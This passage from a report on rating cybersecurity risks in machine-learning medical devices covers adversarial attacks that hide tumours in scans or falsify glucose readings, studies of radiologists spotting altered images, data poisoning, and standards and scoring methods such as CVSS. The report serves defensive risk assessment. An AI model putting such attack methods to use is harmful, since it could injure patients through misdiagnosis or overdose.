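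- The two Σ signs mean that the products are added up over every combination of true condition and answer. The sum is the model's expected risk.
- ER_max is the expected risk of the worst possible model, which would make the costliest mistake for every patient.

The score runs from 0 for the worst possible model to 1 for a model that makes no mistakes. Wiggerthale and colleagues applied it to models that read chest X-rays of emergency patients with a suspected lung infection. They estimated from the literature that about 90% of such patients have neither disease, 10% have pneumonia and 1% have tuberculosis. They then assigned these costs:

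| True condition | Model answers "normal" | Model answers "pneumonia" | Model answers "tuberculosis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tuberculosis | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Missing tuberculosis altogether counts as ten times as harmful as mistaking it for pneumonia, because a patient diagnosed with pneumonia at least receives treatment and follow-up. The worst possible model would have an expected risk of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.

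Two of the three models tested were almost equally accurate, at 77.3% and 76.9%, but scored 0.85 and 0.78 on the new measure because their mistakes were not equally dangerous. The ranking is weak evidence about real patients. No panel of clinicians checked the costs, and the models may have learned partly to recognise age, since all the pneumonia images came from young children and most of the tuberculosis images from adults. Other cost-weighted measures ranked the models in the same order when they used the same costs.

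Both papers concern ordinary errors, but the lung example shows what an attack could do. Suppose a model recognises every case of tuberculosis until an attacker makes it call all of them normal. Accuracy among these emergency patients falls by only one percentage point, because 1% of them have the disease. But the expected risk rises by 10, which lowers the score by 10/29, or about 0.34. A manufacturer that monitored only accuracy could easily miss the attack.

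The score is unsuitable for assigning a severity step to a vulnerability because it multiplies each cost by how common the condition is. This makes sense for errors that occur by chance, but an attacker may choose the victim, and the rarity of tuberculosis does not reduce the harm to a particular patient who has it. For a targeted attack, the team should therefore use the cost for one patient.

The score also doesn't show the absolute size of the harm. If every harm value in the table were ten times higher, the expected risk and its maximum would both rise tenfold and the score would stay the same. Wiggerthale and colleagues consider comparability between uses an advantage, and it may be one for developers comparing models. But a device whose worst mistake wastes an afternoon could have the same score, say 0.85, as one whose worst mistake is fatal, so a safety team needs the unscaled expected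 risk.

### Six more missed cancers

The simpler formula can illustrate an attack on a screening programme. A clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have cancer. The detector normally has a sensitivity of 90% and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. An attacker reduces its sensitivity to 30% without changing the false alarm rate.

Before the attack, the detector finds 9 cancers and misses 1. During the attack, it finds 3 and misses 7, so 6 more people go home with an undetected cancer. False alarms stay at 99. Accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.4%, because the attack adds just 6 errors to the 100 the detector was already making.

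Expected risk shows the change much more clearly. Using two of Wiggerthale and colleagues' cost factors, suppose that a false alarm is a minor harm with a cost of 1 and a missed cancer is a major harm with a cost of 100:

- Before the attack: 1 × 990 × 0.10 + 100 × 10 × 0.10 = 199
- During the attack: 1 × 990 × 0.10 + 100 × 10 × 0.70 = 799

Now suppose a radiologist also reads every scan and catches half of the cancers the detector misses. The table gives averages, so some of its patient counts include halves.

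| | Before the attack | During the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, detector alone | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Missed cancers, with the radiologist | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Expected risk, detector alone | 199 | 799 | 600 |
| Expected risk, with the radiologist | 149 | 449 | 300 |

The radiologist halves the number of cancers missed because of the attack, but the 3 remaining patients still have untreated cancer, and the harm to each of them is just as severe as it would have been without her. She would have to catch at least five out of every six of these cancers to keep the attack from causing more than one extra missed cancer per 1,000 people, and the vulnerability would still be safety-relevant even then.

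The assumption that the radiologist catches half of the detector's misses may also be wrong during an attack. Even if she usually catches half, she might catch many more or many fewer, depending on what the attacker has changed.

### Whether human review makes an attack harmless

A corrupted output can hurt a patient even when the software only aids a clinician who makes the final decision, which is how manufacturers often describe their products.

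A clinician is most likely to catch a wrong output when they have evidence that the attacker hasn't touched. If the attacker has changed only the model's answer, or has added noise too faint to see, the tumour is still visible in the scan. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, expect that an expert could easily catch such an attack because the answer would not match the scan. But if the attacker has removed the tumour from the scan, the radiologist sees the same falsified image that the model analysed.

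Mirsky and colleagues tested this second kind of attack with three radiologists who had two to seven years of experience. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. The attack's reported success rate was 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones. The detailed results suggest a slightly lower rate for removal, because each radiologist found no cancer in 26 to 28 of the 30 patients whose tumours the researchers had removed from the scans. The radiologists did very well on the unaltered scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A prize-winning cancer-detection model did no better on the altered scans, so a second model would not necessarily have helped.

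The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones, perhaps because a false tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removed one leaves what looks like healthy tissue. The warning also led the radiologists to suspect some genuine scans.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on mammograms with five breast radiologists. The altered images changed a diagnostic model's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. The radiologists each recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes in a mixed set of 436 images. After training with pairs of real and altered images, two radiologists improved, one from 35% to 51% and the other from 51% to 65%, but the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. Two of the five also became worse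 at recognising real images. The training was very simple, so better training might work.

Newer studies test images from general-purpose AI models, which anyone can now make without training a special model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to separate synthetic chest X-rays from real ones. The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images overall. The rate was 56.1% for images made from a written description alone and 34.0% for images based on a real X-ray. The 34.0% figure is more relevant to tampering, because an attacker would normally start with a real scan.

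*Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) describes a larger study by Tordjman and colleagues, with 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Only 41% of the radiologists suspected fakes before the researchers mentioned them, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Once they knew some images were fake, they judged about 75% of the images correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, reports no link between accuracy and years of experience, so a hospital can't solve the problem by giving the job to its most senior radiologist.

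Two neuroradiologists did even worse at spotting synthetic images in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a 2026 study of scans of pituitary tumours. They labelled 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic, which is little better than guessing.

Only Mirsky and colleagues measured what radiologists would diagnose from altered scans. In the other studies, radiologists judged whether images were genuine, which is a different task. A radiologist might believe a fake is real and still reach the right diagnosis from the patient's history. However, most of the radiologists in these studies were looking for fakes, which they rarely do at work. The studies also provided little of the other information a clinic has, such as earlier scans. Zhou and colleagues point out that such records could expose an image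 that doesn't belong to the patient.

Looking for fakes would also be impractical as a routine defence. Wang and colleagues' radiologists wrongly labelled 7.6% of real images as synthetic. At that rate, a radiologist checking 10,000 scans that included one fake would flag about 760 genuine scans and still have less than an even chance of catching the fake. The calculation is rough, because four out of five images in the study were synthetic and readers might be less suspicious in a clinic. Even a much lower rate of false suspicion would flag too many genuine scans to be practical.

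Human review can fail without any change to the scan. If a clinic uses a detector to decide which scans a radiologist reads, the radiologist can correct a false alarm but never sees the scan of a patient whose cancer the detector missed. In the stroke case, a specialist may read every scan correctly and still reach the urgent one too late. A clinician may also defer to software that has usually been right, a tendency known as automation bias. The radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' trials read the scans without advice from a model, so the trials didn't measure how much a confident wrong answer would have swayed them.

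Human review therefore does not always make an attack harmless. A manufacturer can assign a lower probability of harm if a clinician looks at every case, has evidence the attacker could not have altered, and has time to act on it. The manufacturer should then use the rate at which clinicians catch wrong outputs, measured under a similar attack, not the rate at which they correct the software's ordinary mistakes.

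The same conditions apply when the patient is the reviewer. If an attacker falsifies only the reading sent to the phone, the patient can avoid the overdose by checking the meter's own screen, but may have stopped looking at it because the app is more convenient.

### When the device acts by itself

In the pump version of the insulin adviser, the pump acts on the false reading and injects insulin without anyone's approval. The patient can intervene only once she feels unwell or an alarm sounds, and she may be asleep. The pump could also act on the next false reading before she has recovered from the first, so the effects of small errors could add up.

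This makes an automatic device more dangerous in most cases, but autonomy alone doesn't determine severity. A pump that can deliver at most one extra unit in an hour may be safer than an app that recommends ten units to a trusting patient. Human review reduces the chance that a wrong dose reaches the patient, while a dose limit reduces the size of the largest possible overdose. A limit may therefore lower the severity from critical to minor, if the attacker can't change it too.

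Some patients occasionally need a large dose, so the pump should require approval for doses above the limit, as in the STPA-Sec example, rather than block them. This safeguard again depends on an alert person with a correct reading.

### How many patients one attack reaches

The severity scale describes the injury to one patient. An attacker who falsifies one woman's glucose readings and an attacker who corrupts the model for all 10,000 users may both cause critical injuries, in which case both attacks receive the same rating. The assessment therefore has to record separately how many patients an attack could affect.

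In the screening example, an attack that affects one clinic screening 10,000 people a year causes 60 extra missed cancers a year, or 5 a month. If the same fault is in a software release that 100 such clinics use, it causes about 500 a month. The total harm then depends heavily on how soon someone notices the fault and whether the manufacturer can withdraw the release everywhere at once.

A widespread attack may be easier to notice. A clinic that normally finds seven or eight cancers a month could attribute a month with only two or three to chance, but the same drop across 100 clinics could hardly be chance. Someone has to combine the clinics' results to notice the drop, and the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do so. An attack on one chosen patient would leave no such pattern, so a manufacturer that relies on these statistics still needs to protect individual readings and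 scans.

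## Estimating likelihood when the cause is an attacker

Under ISO 14971, a risk estimate must cover both how badly an attack could injure patients and how probable that harm is. For ordinary faults, a manufacturer can usually estimate the probability from experience. Experience is a much weaker guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses whether, when and where to act.

### What experience can and cannot supply

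In the insulin example, P₁, the chance that a dose follows a badly contaminated reading, was 1 in 10,000, and P₂, the chance that such a dose causes severe hypoglycaemia, was 1 in 20. The 10,000 patients take 14.6 million doses a year, so unwashed fingers cause about 73 severe episodes a year. Both probabilities are invented, but a real manufacturer could measure them and expect them to hold next year, because people will keep eating oranges at about the same rate.

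The likelihood of an attack can change suddenly. A flaw may go unused for five years and then affect every patient in one night because someone has published a tool that exploits it. If the manufacturer blocks one route, the attacker can look for another.

A clean record is also weak evidence of a low attack rate. If attacks arrived at random, at an average rate of one every 20 months, a product would still have about a 5% chance of going five years without one. Five years without an attack therefore can't comfortably rule out even that rate, and the assumption of a steady rate is doubtful.

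The shortage of experience is worse for machine-learning devices. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) quotes a warning from BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to machine-learning risks, that the real-world experience available for other devices "is lacking" for devices with AI. A manufacturer may therefore struggle to estimate how often its model fails even without an attack.

### How a guessed P₁ hides a severe attack

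Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the insulin adviser's cloud server to raise every patient's recommended dose, and each of the 10,000 patients takes one excessive dose before the manufacturer notices. If P₂ is 1 in 20, the attack causes about 500 cases of severe hypoglycaemia.

To compare the risk from this flaw with the risk from unwashed fingers, the safety team needs the probability of such an attack in a given year, which it guesses because it has no data.

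| Guessed chance of the attack in a year | Average severe cases a year | Compared with the 73 from unwashed fingers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | About 1,500 times fewer |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | About 15 times fewer |
| 1 in 7 | 71 | About the same |
| 1 in 2 | 250 | More than three times as many |

The team has no information that would show which row is right. If it picks 1 in 10,000 because it has never seen an attack, the flaw ranks far below unwashed fingers and the company may decide to accept it, even though the calculated result mostly reflects the team's guess.

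The average is also misleading because it doesn't show that the cases would all occur at once. An average of 0.05 cases a year here means none in almost every year and 500 in a single day, when ambulances and emergency departments could not treat everyone promptly. More of those patients would probably die than if the cases had been spread over many years.

The P₂ of 1 in 20 comes from accidents, in which a patient who suspects an error can measure again and get a correct dose. An intruder who controls the server can falsify the second recommendation as well. If that raised P₂ to 1 in 5, the attack would cause 2,000 severe cases instead of 500. Researchers can't measure an unknown attacker's intentions by experiment, but they can study P₂ once they have specified the attack. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, tested how radiologists responded to altered lung scans.

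The August 2025 draft of ISO's *Medical devices*, a guide to machine learning under ISO 14971, recommends estimating risk from severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, which it notes can be the case for some machine-learning risks. A less drastic option is to set P₁ to 1, as if the attack were certain, and keep the estimate of P₂. Under either method, a low guess at the probability of an attack no longer reduces the estimated risk of the server flaw.

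Severity alone is a poor way to rank flaws. Two attacks that could each kill a patient get the same rating, even if one needs an administrator's stolen password and a month of expert work, while anybody with a phone could carry out the other. A manufacturer that can't fix every flaw at once needs some way to decide which to fix first.

### Exploitability instead of probability

The FDA recommends assessing exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a vulnerability. Its guidance on applications to market a device states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. The FDA reissued the guidance on 3 February 2026, but NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reports in *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) that the new edition added no technical requirements and mainly updated the text to match new quality-management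 rules.

The change makes the question easier to investigate. An engineer can check whether an insulin adviser's app accepts readings from a meter it doesn't recognise, even though she can't find out how often criminals will attack the adviser next year.

The FDA's position is probably too strong as a general statement, because ransomware hits hospitals often enough for insurers to price the risk. The position is much more convincing for a targeted attack on one company's model, which may have no precedent.

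Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a more moderate rating that covers the device's whole life. The moderate rating is harder to justify because the FDA expects exploitability to rise as a device ages. If a hired tester can exploit a flaw today, attackers will probably find it easier in five years, when better tools are available. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and the FDA wants manufacturers to design these out rather than rate them.

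The FDA also recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop and replay messages. A manufacturer therefore can't rate a flaw in the cancer detector as hard to exploit just because scans never leave the hospital. Replay is easy to overlook. If the glucose meter signs each reading digitally, the app will notice if an attacker changes 110 to 260. But the attacker could record a signed reading of 260 and send it again a week later, unless the app also checks when the meter took it.

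Many flaws are easy to exploit but never attract an attacker, because most criminals want money and gain nothing from a stranger's overdose. Researchers who have demonstrated attacks on medical models generally report little or no sign of them in practice. This is a fair reason not to call an attack probable just because a flaw is exploitable. The flaw still matters, because a manufacturer cannot know when somebody with a motive will appear, and some attackers, such as those who use ransomware, can injure patients without meaning to.

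Like the severity scale, exploitability leaves out how many patients an attack would reach. A flaw in a meter's Bluetooth link may be easy to exploit, but only by someone near the patient. Breaking into the cloud server is harder but could affect all 10,000 patients. Ranking the two flaws by a single exploitability rating would put the Bluetooth flaw first.

Jung and Son report that MDCG 2019-16, the main European guidance on device cybersecurity, still defines security risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company that sells in both markets could use its exploitability rating to choose a probability level for the European file. It should say so, because a reader might otherwise mistake a level such as "remote" for a measured frequency.

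### What makes a model easier to attack

The exploitability of a flaw in ordinary software depends on factors like whether the attacker needs a password or has to be nearby. For a machine-learning device, the team also has to consider several facts about the model.

The team should usually assess access to the input first, because without it an attacker cannot use even a perfect copy of the model against a patient. The team should trace the input back to its source and list everyone who could alter it on the way, including through peripheral devices. If patients type their own readings into their phones, anyone who can use those phones can alter the input.

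Knowledge of the model helps an attacker more in some attacks than in others. It makes invisible changes to a scan much easier to calculate, but the attacker in the glucose experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues succeeded without it. A manufacturer can therefore lower its likelihood estimate somewhat for keeping an image model's weights secret, but hardly at all for a dosing model.

Many attacks demonstrated in the laboratory work only on digital files. For example, an attacker can make a calculated change to every pixel of a CT scan only after the scanner has produced the image, because nobody could place such a pattern inside a patient and the scanner's noise would blur it. An attack is physically realisable if it also works on a real object that a sensor then measures. Physically realisable attacks matter most for devices that take ordinary photographs, such as an app that examines skin,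 because something in front of the camera might mislead the model without anyone breaking into a system. If a published attack works only on files, the team should say so and check who can access them.

Retraining a model can make a successful attack less likely or more likely. A locked model gives an attacker a fixed target and as much time as they like. Retraining may stop an existing attack from working, but the manufacturer shouldn't count on it. Jia and Liao's forged heart waveform often worked even on models of different designs, and a retrained model is likely to be more similar to its earlier version than those models were to each other. Retraining on users' data also gives attackers a chance to poison that data.

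Finally, the team should ask whether one attack would work on many devices. Suppose an expert needs 1,000 hours to develop an attack. Few attackers would spend that long to attack one patient, but if the attack works on all 10,000 copies of the app, the work averages six minutes per victim. Copies of a released model normally have identical weights, so reuse is common unless each attack has to fit a particular patient's data. An expert can also pass the finished tool to people who could not have made it themselves.

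Some of these facts can make an attack more likely while others make it less likely, and adding them up can mislead. For example, if the attacker has no access to the input, knowledge of the model hardly matters. It is safer to describe a complete attack, from entry to altered output, and rate it by its hardest necessary step.

### What robustness tests can prove

In a robustness test, engineers disturb or attack a model and measure how often its output changes. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but an outsider might not be able to exploit it in a clinic, because the engineers may have had access that an outsider would lack.

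A failed attack shows only that particular people, using particular methods for a limited time, didn't succeed. An attacker can study the defence and then choose a method that the engineers never tried. Jia and Liao's results showed that resistance to one kind of attack may help little against another.

Success rates are also easy to misread. Suppose an attack changes the detector's answer on 5% of test scans. If random noise did this, each patient would face a 1 in 20 chance of a wrong answer. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead test many patients' scans in private and use only those on which the attack works. With 100 patients to choose from, and assuming that the attack's success on one scan is independent of the others, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is:

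1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4%

A 5% success rate therefore protects one chosen patient fairly well, but it does almost nothing to stop an attacker who will accept any victim.

A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out an attack, which testing alone cannot do. In the simplified cancer detector described earlier, with its 50,176 weights of +0.001 or −0.001, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the score by at most 50.176 × ε. To hide the cancer in the scan that scores 0.5, an attacker has to lower the score to zero. Changing each pixel by at most two brightness steps out of 255 can lower the score by at most 0.39, so no attacker, however skilled, can hide the cancer with changes that small. Three steps can lower it by up to 0.59, which is enough to hide the cancer.

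Researchers can calculate similar guarantees, called certificates, for some real neural networks, but usually only for small changes. Each certificate covers one particular input and one kind of change. Another patient's scan that scored only 0.1 could be classified differently after a change of about half a brightness step. An attacker can also make changes larger than the certificate covers, such as removing a whole tumour from a scan. The certificate has to be recalculated whenever the manufacturer retrains the model.

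*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists fuzz testing and penetration testing among the evidence that applications for AI devices should include. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. It could show that the detector crashes on a damaged file, but would probably not reveal that a valid file with an altered tumour fools it. A penetration test could show whether an outsider can get that file into the hospital's archive. A manufacturer needs to know both whether an outsider can insert the file and whether the file would fool the model, so passing a test of one does not remove the need to test the other.

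Robustness tests are most useful as evidence of exploitability if the report describes the effort involved. A reviewer learns more from "Two specialists with the model's weights failed to hide a tumour in 40 hours" than from "95% robust". Even then, the result supports a lower rating only for the version the specialists tested and the kinds of attack they tried.

### Guidance that covers attacks on models

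Documents on machine learning in device risk management vary a lot in how directly they address attackers. BS/AAMI 34971 is one of the older ones. According to Hill, AAMI published it in 2022, the FDA recognised it, and the British standards body BSI released its own edition in 2023.

Hill reproduces its risk categories, which cover data quality, bias, overtrust, and data storage, security and privacy. The last group contains privacy failures, bias due to privacy, and inability to contact a patient. The list does not include adversarial attack. "Incorrect data" could include a falsified glucose reading, but a team working through the list would have little reason to consider that an attacker might have chosen the reading.

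ISO published its international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June (ISO, 2026). As a technical specification, it offers guidance and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The drafts list information security among the risks. In the August 2025 draft, ISO suggested that a risk team "can require" people who understand security controls for connected devices. It strengthened this to "should include" in the final draft of February 2026. The 2025 draft's examples of controls include restricting who can change data and designing entry fields that accept only realistic values. Such a field would reject a glucose reading of 2,600 but not the false 260.

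NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes the table of example hazards as the most useful part of the published specification. The subjects NSF lists from the table's 15 rows include data quality, overfitting, bias and data storage. Adversarial attack is not listed by name, though it could fit under several of the listed subjects.

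The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover prompt injection. NSF argues that the boundary is unclear, for example when a manufacturer restricts a language model to a fixed set of answers and uses it as a classifier. The manufacturer would have to decide whether the specification applied and justify the decision in its risk file.

AAMI CR515 deals with attacks much more directly. According to its public scope, AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025) covers threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's security risk standard, and leaves ordinary software threats to other documents, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*. Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in CR515, including data poisoning, adversarial inputs, model inversion,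 membership inference, tampering with outputs, and compromised machine-learning libraries.

The FDA's recognition of CR515 took effect on 19 February 2026, Arnett reports in *24×7*, a magazine for hospital equipment managers. Manufacturers can now declare conformity with it in an application, but they don't have to use it. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, told Arnett he has seen the FDA copy text from recognised standards into letters about deficient applications and into inspection findings. A manufacturer that ignores CR515 may still have to answer questions based on it.

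The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is apparently still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported the draft's release on 6 January 2025, and Jung and Son described it as a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, which ranks below its main priorities.

According to Jung and Son, the draft lists data poisoning, model inversion, model stealing, model evasion (the use of adversarial inputs) and data leakage. It also lists overfitting, bias and performance drift, which usually happen without an attacker. Including them is reasonable because an attacker can cause or exploit such faults, and an engineer who sees performance decline may not know at first whether someone caused it. The FDA wants manufacturers to connect these threats to specific hazard scenarios for the device and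 choose controls, tests and monitoring to match. Hogan Lovells lists some of the recommended protections, including adversarial training, checks on the source of training data, and monitoring for unusual inputs.

The draft already seems to matter in practice. The law firm Hogan Lovells has noticed a sharp rise in the FDA's questions about AI-specific security threats, including for products whose only connection is a USB port. This is the firm's impression from its own work, not a count, but it fits Henry's experience.

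### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, which covers most devices above the lowest class.

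The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Unlike ISO 14971, which starts from injuries, Article 15 starts from types of attack. A manufacturer could conclude under ISO 14971 that membership inference injures nobody and leave it out of the safety file, but would still have to consider it under Article 15, which explicitly covers confidentiality. This partly answers Jung and Son's concern that safety processes filter out threats that cause no obvious injury. However, Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so someone still has to judge how serious each risk is.

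MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how the AI Act and the device regulations fit together. The group advises on European device law and issued the document in June 2025. Jung and Son summarise it as emphasising robust cybersecurity for high-risk medical AI before and after sale. That confirms the aim of Article 15 but does little to help a safety team compare two flaws.

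### Lists without a rating method

Critics complain that these documents name threats without explaining how to rate them. NSF says ISO/TS 24971-2 mentions matters such as when a change in performance should cause concern, but rarely explains how to measure them or where to set a limit. Henry says CR515 doesn't make clear how its considerations fit into the usual software design controls, so companies may apply them differently. Jung and Son cite a scoping review that reached a similar conclusion about device cybersecurity rules in general. They also say Korea's cybersecurity guideline introduces the term "AI security" but specifies no requirements particular to AI.

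A list of threats can create false confidence. A manufacturer could include all 15 threats from CR515, guess that each is "unlikely", and have a file that looks complete.

NSF itself accepts that a technical specification can arguably leave out measurement methods, because it has to serve many kinds of device. Matt Williams, AAMI's vice president of standards, told Arnett that the consensus report format exists for urgent subjects where practice changes quickly and evidence can lag behind. He has no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a full standard but does not rule it out. Henry considers CR515's list of threats valuable, and would use IEC 81001-5-1 to organise the security work and add the listed threats where they apply.

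These replies justify not setting universal probabilities. A fixed probability for "adversarial input" would be meaningless because the danger depends on the device and its connections. The replies are less convincing as a defence of having no common procedure, because two competent teams could cite the same documents and still rate the same flaw very differently.

The FDA's 2026 guidance partly solves this. It recommends that an application describe how the manufacturer scored security risks before and after adding controls, its criteria for accepting those risks, and how it transfers them to the safety assessment. A reviewer can then see that a low rating depends on, say, the secrecy of the model's weights, and ask what happens if someone steals them. But the manufacturer still has to choose the scoring method.

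## Methods that assign a safety class to a vulnerability

A manufacturer can choose among several published procedures for turning judgements about exploitability and severity into a class, a score or a priority. The ones described here come from general device security, ordinary computing and the car industry. None was designed for machine-learning devices, so makers of those devices have to borrow them. Chase and colleagues, whose 2026 paper covers attacks on models, do not propose a scheme for assigning safety classes either.

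The procedures also differ in their output. The TIR57 sort separates flaws that could injure a patient from those that could not. The FDA's matrix separates acceptable from unacceptable risks of injury. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision about how soon to act.

### The FDA's matrix

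The FDA's 2016 guidance describes a procedure for flaws in devices already on the market. It has four steps:

1. The manufacturer rates the flaw's exploitability. It may use a reasonable worst-case estimate or assume that the attack is certain, but the FDA suggests a scoring tool such as CVSS version 3.0. It should also consider how much weight the tool gives to each factor.
2. The manufacturer rates the severity of the possible patient harm, for example on the five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic.
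3. It takes account of existing safeguards. These include compensating controls, which users apply outside the device, such as settings that block access to it from the hospital network.
4. It looks up the combination of exploitability and severity in a matrix. The result is either *controlled*, meaning that the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptable, or *uncontrolled*, meaning that it is not.

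The FDA's own matrix is only an example, and each manufacturer has to decide where the boundary runs. The insulin adviser's manufacturer might use this invented one:

| Exploitability | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled |
| Medium | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
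| High | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |

The FDA accepts that some cases will fall near the boundary but still wants a yes-or-no answer. This is sensible because the two classes carry different duties, and a manufacturer must either report a flaw or not. However, a small difference of opinion can change the class. Another company might reasonably mark the "low, critical" cell as uncontrolled, and the two companies would then treat the same flaw differently.

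Two of the FDA's examples show that the class of a vulnerability can depend on the device's other protections. In both, someone discovers an unused, open communication port. The first device has a design feature that prevents anyone from installing firmware remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled. The second device has no such protection. An attacker could install altered firmware and compromise the device's essential performance, so the risk is uncontrolled.

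The first port may still be safety-relevant, because someone standing next to the device might be able to injure a patient through it. The "controlled" class therefore contains both flaws that can't injure anyone and flaws that could but probably won't, so it is not the same as "data-or-effectiveness-only". A manufacturer that uses the matrix should record which kind each flaw is, since a new way of reaching the port could make the second kind dangerous.

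Evidence of an attack does not determine the class either. In another of the FDA's examples, malware has infected a blood gas analyser, but the risk is controlled because the manufacturer finds that the malware does not alter the device's data or performance. By contrast, the risk is uncontrolled when a fixed password would let a stranger reprogram an implanted device such as a pacemaker, even though the manufacturer rates the password's exploitability as only moderate and knows of no attack.

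Compensating controls can change the class quickly. The FDA describes a manufacturer that has no patch ready and tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks, which controls the risk until the patch arrives. This would be harder for the insulin adviser because its model runs on a cloud server. Disconnecting the app would stop the recommendations, so the team would have to rate the outage as a separate risk.

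### MITRE's rubric for CVSS

Security teams commonly use CVSS to compare flaws. An analyst chooses a value for each of several metrics, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how badly the attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula then converts the list of values, called a vector, into a score.

Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, point out that CVSS was built for office systems. It does not prompt an analyst to consider a device's essential performance or what happens in a clinic. The two MITRE researchers therefore wrote a series of questions to guide the analyst, with help from the FDA, manufacturers, hospitals and safety experts. The procedure is roughly as follows:

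1. The manufacturer assembles a group whose members understand security and privacy, the device's design, the possible effects on patients, how clinicians use the device and how it connects to other systems.
2. The group identifies the underlying flaw, since one flaw may allow several attacks.
3. It answers the questions for each metric. Each answer leads to another question or suggests a value. If several answers are possible, the group chooses the worst case.
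4. If nobody knows an answer, the group records "unknown", and the rubric supplies the value that gives the highest score.
5. Some answers carry a flag, "Potential Impact to Patient Safety". A flag tells the group that it may need a separate hazard analysis.

The group finishes with a CVSS 3.0 score, the vector used to calculate it and a record of its answers. Users have built calculators for the rubric, according to MITRE's *CVSS Rubric for Medical Devices Calculators*.

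For example, the rubric includes questions about where an attacker must be. Suppose an attacker can change glucose readings as they travel from the meter to the phone over a wireless link that doesn't use an internet protocol. If the link's range is about 10 feet or less, the suggested value is "local". If the range is longer or unknown, the suggested value is "adjacent". A flaw that an attacker can reach through the cloud server gets "network", which raises the score more than the other two values. A hospital's firewall makes no difference at this stage, because Coley and Chase found no clear way to represent one in the basic score.

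The flag is more useful than the score for assigning a safety class, because a serious data leak can score high while a dangerous flaw that is hard to reach can score low. But the flag is only the start of the safety analysis. An analyst still has to work out how the falsified reading would change the dose and how that dose would affect the patient.

The FDA qualified the rubric as a Medical Device Development Tool in October 2020, according to MITRE, so manufacturers can rely on it for a stated purpose. The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* limits that purpose to urgent disclosures about devices already on the market and says the vector should always accompany the score.

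The FDA explicitly excludes two other uses, one of which is justifying a design before sale. Some manufacturers had scored each threat before and after adding a safeguard, which the FDA compared to claiming "non-inferiority to doing nothing". The design may still be poor even if the safeguard is better than none.

The other excluded use is assessing a chain of flaws. The FDA notes that there is no accepted way to add up the risks of individual vulnerabilities. Under the rubric, analysts must score each flaw in isolation and consider only what an attacker needs for that flaw. This seriously limits its use for machine-learning devices, because some attacks on models become dangerous only in combination. For example, an analyst who scores the theft of the cancer detector's model by itself will see only a loss of confidentiality.

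### Two kinds of safety value in CVSS 4.0

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, published version 4.0 in November 2023. The new version separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to *subsequent systems*, the other systems the attack affects. For a flaw in the glucose meter, the meter is the vulnerable system, and the app and the pump are subsequent systems. Version 3.0 handled this with a single metric called scope, which manufacturers in the rubric's trials found difficult to apply.

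Version 4.0 also deals with injuries to people directly, in two places that are easy to confuse.

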